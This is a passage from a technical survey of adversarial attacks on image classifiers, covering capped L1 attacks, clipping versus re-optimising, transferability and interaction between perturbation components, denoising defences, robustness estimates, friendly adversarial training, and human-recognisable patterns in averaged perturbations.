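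Recent work on L1 attacks separates the effect of altering a finished perturbation from that of re-optimising it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the usual limit on the L1 norm and added a cap on the change to any one feature. They used three attacks:

- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- SLIDE, which moves only the features with the largest gradients;
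- Fast Minimum-Norm, which looks for the smallest perturbation.

Each attack ran on six networks with ordinary training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which gives 18 settings. After every step, the attack moved the perturbation to the nearest point that satisfied the L1 limit, the cap and the valid pixel range.

For each setting, Shirian and colleagues picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. The median share kept was 97%, but the selection rule guaranteed most of that, so the tightness of the caps is more informative. The caps ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, and the median of the largest change fell by about 80%.

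The capped perturbations were less sparse. Shirian and colleagues measured the spread by dividing the squared L1 norm by the squared L2 norm, which gives the number of changed features if all the changes are equal in size. This ratio rose by a median of 177%. Some increase is unavoidable, because an attack that uses all of an L1 limit of 4 with a cap of 16/255 has to change at least 64 features.

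The four-feature classifier behaves the same way. The smallest L1 perturbation changes the first feature by 1.25. With a cap of 0.6 on each feature, the smallest successful perturbation is (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0), which changes three features and has an L1 norm of 1.6. The attack still succeeds if the L1 limit is above 1.6. High success under a cap may therefore partly reflect L1 limits that were looser than most images required.

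Shirian and colleagues also tried letting the attack finish without a cap, then clipping any change above 16/255 to that value. The table gives success rates on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18.

| Attack | Clipped afterwards | Optimised under the cap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% | 45 points |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | 3.8% | 91.9% | 88 points |

The difference between the two attacks fits the earlier account of surplus margin, because Fast Minimum-Norm ends close to the decision boundary, while APGD, with its fixed budget, often ends further past it than misclassification requires. The comparison covers only one network and one cap.

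Clipping reduces the largest changes, which tend to matter most, but returns none of them to zero, so the number of changed features stays the same. Restoring usually works best on the weakest changes and leaves the large ones as they are. Clipping to a fixed cap can also break the attack, whereas the removal methods undo any step that does. The 88 points therefore don't measure what an attacker would lose by removing redundant features.

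The experiment shows that features can often substitute for one another. A large change may be necessary in a finished perturbation, yet the attack can do without it if it is allowed to change other features more. The experiment doesn't show how many changes an attacker could undo without re-optimising. For Fast Minimum-Norm, the near-total failure after clipping suggests that there was little slack of any kind.

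Adding a cap also helped APGD find adversarial examples that it otherwise missed. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped attack allowed every perturbation that the capped attack did, so it missed existing adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images. On a ResNet-50, where the capped attack also did better, running APGD five times instead of once reduced the gap from 4 percentage points to 2. So even on standard ImageNet networks, part of the distance to the minimum comes from searches that end too soon or in the wrong place.

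## Does the removable noise serve any purpose?

A change that isn't needed to fool one network may still help fool another, or the same network after someone resizes or filters the image. Restoring features to their original values uses up the margin that would keep the attack working in those cases. If the features' effects add up, the margin of an irreducible perturbation is at most what its least useful change contributes, because undoing that change makes the attack fail. With hundreds of changed features, that contribution is small, so the image is almost on the decision boundary.

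Suppose network 1 is the classifier with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and network 2 has weights 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both have a clean margin of −5.

| Perturbation | L2 | Margin on network 1 | Margin on network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 5 | 5 |
| Features 3 and 4 restored (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 2 | −1 |
| All changes shrunk to 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 2.07 |

Restoring the two features that matter least to network 1 breaks the attack on network 2, which relies on them most. Shrinking all four changes until their L2 norm matches that of the two remaining changes leaves both attacks working. The attack on network 2 therefore fails because of which changes were removed, not because the perturbation is smaller.

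### Margin and transfer between networks

An attacker without access to the target network can attack a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope that the adversarial example transfers, meaning that it fools the target too. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive how much of an attack's effect carries over. If the target's loss is roughly linear, an L2 perturbation of length ε made on the surrogate raises it by

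ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where g is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. An attack made directly on the target would raise the loss by ε · ‖g‖.

In the example, the cosine is 0.82. The smallest L2 perturbation for network 1 raises network 2's margin by only 3.83, but it needs to raise it by 5 to reach network 2's boundary. The perturbation therefore has to be 30% longer, which gives it a margin of 1.52 on network 1. That margin isn't needed to fool network 1, but the attack can't transfer to network 2 without it.

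Demontis and colleagues say it is widely acknowledged that high-confidence attacks transfer better than minimum-distance ones, and they illustrate the idea with a diagram. Their experiments don't compare the two kinds because they used only high-confidence attacks. On MNIST 8s and 9s, they found that strongly regularised surrogates, which were trained to be smooth, produced examples that transferred better on average. Those surrogates also took larger perturbations to fool.

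To measure the effect of confidence, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one, and raised κ, the confidence margin the attack aims for, from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the second network rose roughly linearly until κ reached 20, where it was close to 100%. When the second network used a defence called defensive distillation, the attack needed a κ of 40 to reach that rate. These are small, old networks, but the experiment changes only the margin.

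*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports a mild negative correlation between perturbation size and transfer. Images whose adversarial examples fooled more networks tended to need smaller changes. Although this seems to suggest that larger perturbations hurt transfer, it compares different images and is compatible with a larger margin helping any given image. An image near the boundary of every network is easy to attack, and its examples transfer easily.

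A limited search found no experiment that measured transfer before and after restoring features. Nguyen and colleagues tested their cleaned examples only on the network they had attacked. The closest evidence comes from Ozbulak and colleagues, whose regional attack often failed to fool a second network when it used the smallest masks. That attack could compensate by enlarging the remaining changes, which restoring features doesn't allow. Restoring features therefore probably reduces transfer, but by an unknown amount.

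### Changes that back each other up

Margin isn't the only thing that affects transfer. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, studied how the parts of a perturbation depend on one another. They define the interaction between two changes as the difference that one makes to the other's Shapley value, its average contribution to the attack. Computing this for every pair would take far too long, but they prove that the average over all pairs is

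(1/(n − 1)) · average over i of [v(all) − v(all except i) − v(only i) + v(none)].

Here n is the number of changes and v is the highest wrong label's score minus the true label's score, which is the margin in an untargeted attack. The first two terms give the margin lost when only feature i returns to its original value, which is what the single-feature test checks. The last two terms subtract the margin that the same change adds when it is the only change made to the clean image.

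In the earlier example of two regions that can substitute for each other, changing one alone raises the margin by 2, but restoring one while the other stays changed leaves the margin the same, so the interaction is −2. If two changes instead add 2 to the margin only as a pair, making one alone adds nothing and restoring one lowers the margin by 2, so the interaction is +2. Negative interaction therefore means that changes can substitute for each other, which is one way for them to be redundant. Surplus margin can also make changes redundant, even when they don't interact. After the sign step in the table, for example, all four features are redundant on network 1, but every interaction is zero because the effects add up.

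Wang and colleagues generated perturbations on four ImageNet networks, using various settings and stopping each attack at the same L2 norm. Perturbations with lower average interaction transferred better. They then added a penalty on interaction to PGD, calculated over a 16 × 16 grid because calculating it over single pixels took too much computation. With a limit of 16/255 per feature, the penalty raised the success rate of examples made on DenseNet-201 and tested on Inception v4 from 37.6% to 63.0%, and of examples made on ResNet-34 and tested on Inception v3 from 29.4% to 56.4%.

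The penalty can make an attack less successful against the networks it targets. When Wang and colleagues added it to an attack on three networks together, success against one of them, ResNet-152, fell from 99.9% to 94.1%, while success against Inception v3, which was not among the three, rose from 67.6% to 80.6%. Changes that work only in combination seem to be specific to the network used to compute them, and to lose their effect when another network responds differently to one of them.

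The theory is less settled than the experiments. Wang and colleagues say they "partially" prove the negative correlation. A follow-up, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), claims to prove it fully and argues that twelve existing ways of improving transfer all reduce interaction. It also says, more cautiously, that this reduction "may to some extent" be a common factor.

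If these results hold, trimming could harm transfer in a second way. When two changes can replace each other, a removal procedure undoes one and keeps the other. The attack then depends on the remaining change, and the example won't transfer to a network that this change doesn't affect. Nobody appears to have measured the interaction between changes before and after removal, so this is still a prediction.

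*Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses redundancy inside the network rather than in the perturbation. While the attack runs, the method randomly drops some of a vision transformer's attention weights, which control how much each image patch draws on the others. This improves transfer from vision transformers to other models, but the method does not restore any pixels.

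### Why filtering out noise is a weak defence

To clean an image, a defender has to remove the part of the perturbation that keeps the label wrong. Removing only redundant changes leaves the adversarial label in place by definition, no matter how much it shrinks the perturbation.

Surplus margin also lets an attack succeed despite a filter that weakens every change, much as FGSM still worked after the random deletions by Niu and colleagues. A filter tested only on trimmed or minimum-norm examples will therefore look more effective than it is, because an attacker who expects the filter can aim for a larger margin.

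A working denoiser has to pick out the part of the perturbation that fools the classifier. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) trained networks to recover the perturbation from the attacked image alone. On an equal mix of adversarial, randomly noisy and clean ImageNet pictures, the best of three denoisers raised accuracy from 63.08% to 89.11%. The perturbations it reconstructed from PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 also fooled a ResNet-18 77.5% of the time, so what it removed was itself a working attack. The rates for the other two denoisers were 66.5% and 70.5%. The accuracy test used attacks that were not designed to get past the denoiser, so it provides little evidence of how the denoiser would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

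Some small alterations disrupt an attack without removing any noise. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) found that enlarging images from 330 × 330 to 331 × 331 pixels stopped most adversarial examples from transferring between the two sizes, for both single-step and iterative attacks. These examples were untrimmed, so surplus margin evidently gives limited protection when the pattern shifts relative to the network's filters. A trimmed example would start with less surplus margin.

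### What redundancy does to robustness estimates

Researchers report robustness either as the share of images on which an attack can fool the model within a fixed perturbation limit or as the typical distance to an adversarial example. Redundant changes don't affect the first measure, because undoing them leaves the model fooled and the perturbation within the limit.

The exception is when evaluators run an attack without the relevant limit and then discard the perturbations that are too large. Removing noise can bring some of these under the limit and so raise the success rate. The pointwise attack of Schott and colleagues did this for L0 by trimming salt-and-pepper noise. The same can happen when evaluators count how many examples from an L-infinity attack satisfy an L2 limit.

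Distance estimates are more vulnerable, because redundant changes loosen the upper bound that an attack gives. In an extreme case, FGSM with an ε of 0.25 on MNIST produces perturbations whose L2 norm before clipping is close to 7 for nearly every image, because 0.25 × √784 = 7. If the attack fooled the network on both, an image just inside the decision boundary and one far from it would get almost the same reported distance, so the average would mostly reflect the experimenter's choice of ε.

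Removing noise tightens the bound only in norms that the removal lowers, so it rarely helps with L-infinity. It also can't correct a perturbation that points in a poor direction. Demontis and colleagues avoid relying on the size of individual perturbations by plotting security evaluation curves, where surplus margin at one perturbation limit doesn't affect the points at smaller limits.

### Training on examples with less surplus

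Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, is another test of whether the surplus is useful. The standard version runs PGD for a fixed number of steps on every training image and trains on the result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that these steps often push an image so far over the decision boundary that it lands among clean images of another class. The network then has to give similar inputs different labels, which lowers its accuracy on clean images.

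Their alternative, friendly adversarial training, looks for the misclassified example with the lowest loss, subject to a small required margin. In practice, they stop PGD τ steps after the network first misclassifies the example, or immediately if τ = 0. If no step fools the network, PGD runs to the end. The method limits surplus margin but doesn't restore any features.

Training on examples with a little surplus noise made two networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying τ, the number of extra steps the attack took after the first wrong label. Accuracy under attack rose with τ at first and levelled off beyond about two extra steps, while accuracy on clean images fell as τ grew.

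The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for larger networks, as percentages. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The last three rows use a slightly deeper network design than the first three.

| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
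| Friendly, training limit 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| Friendly, training limit 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| Friendly TRADES, limit 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| Friendly TRADES, limit 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |

With the smaller limit, friendly training raised accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points and left robustness nearly unchanged. With the larger limit, its accuracy against PGD was four points higher than with standard training, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower. On a ResNet-18, standard training broke down at limits above about 0.06, roughly 16/255, so friendly training mainly makes larger limits usable. For TRADES, the larger limit raised accuracy against PGD by only half a point.

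Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce accuracy on clean images. Their tables compare friendly training only with other kinds of adversarial training, so they don't show how much clean accuracy it loses relative to ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues copied the figures for standard adversarial training and TRADES from earlier papers, although they used the same evaluation procedures. Differences of half a point are too small to support strong conclusions.

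Other researchers soon adopted the method. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) included it in a comparison of training settings on CIFAR-10, raising τ by one at set points during training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) combined it with a new training loss and kept two extra steps after misclassification. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) used it because it balanced clean accuracy with robustness and had already worked on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Such adoption is weaker evidence for the method than an independent test against newer attacks would be.

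### Noise that hides a recognisable pattern

"Noise" has yet another meaning in work on what perturbations look like. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) claimed that perturbations contain information people can recognise, and that this information is the main reason networks make mistakes. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea more fully. It defines noise as whatever hides the recognisable pattern, and assumes that this noise differs from one network to the next.

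The researchers reduce the noise by averaging. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures, they made ten copies with slightly different random noise and attacked each copy on 270 networks, which gave 2,700 perturbations to average per picture. Independent noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so it could fall by a factor of about 52. But the ten copies share any noise specific to the network they were attacked on, so that noise would fall by a factor closer to √270, or about 16.

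The averaged perturbation from an untargeted attack often looked like the object in the original picture with its light and dark areas reversed, which would lower the object's contrast. People who saw only the averaged perturbations from an iterated sign attack chose the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases. A VGG-16 network's accuracy was 56.0% on the same perturbations and 5.5% on perturbations from a single network, which is about the same as guessing. Targeted attacks tended to add traits of the target instead. For example, when the attack turned a hen into a cock, the averaged perturbation made the hen's crest larger and redder.

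The averaged perturbations also transferred well. Menn and colleagues set every change to +0.02 or -0.02, keeping its sign, so that all the perturbations were the same size, and tested them on four networks outside the 270. The averaged perturbations reduced average accuracy from 81.8% on clean pictures to 13.2%. Perturbations made on a ResNet-50 alone reduced it only to 63.3%, even though that ResNet-50 was one of the four test networks. The noise that averaging removes therefore does little to fool other networks.

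Removable noise may still be essential for attacking the network it was computed on. In the earlier example, the smallest L2 perturbation is (0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17) for network 1 and (0.38, 0.38, 0.58, 0.58) for network 2, and their average is (0.53, 0.44, 0.46, 0.37). Replacing network 1's perturbation with the average improves the margin on network 2 from −1.17 to −0.58, but lowers the margin on network 1 from zero to −0.29. Averaging removed something necessary for the attack on network 1, although that network's perturbation was irreducible and had no features to restore.

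Averaging also gives features new values instead of restoring their original ones, without checking the label. Conversely, a feature in the recognisable pattern can still be restorable. If an attack has plenty of surplus margin, the network may give the same wrong label after any one pixel of the reversed object is restored.

One of Menn and colleagues' experiments restored pixels a whole region at a time. They used outlines drawn by human annotators to keep only the changes inside the object or only those in the background. Changes inside the object lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Changes to the background lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background was larger. For the iterated sign attack, restoring the background raised accuracy from 13.2% to at least 32.2%. The background changes were thus removable for many pictures, if any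 wrong label counts as success, but in roughly a fifth or more of the tests, removing them changed a wrong label to the right one.
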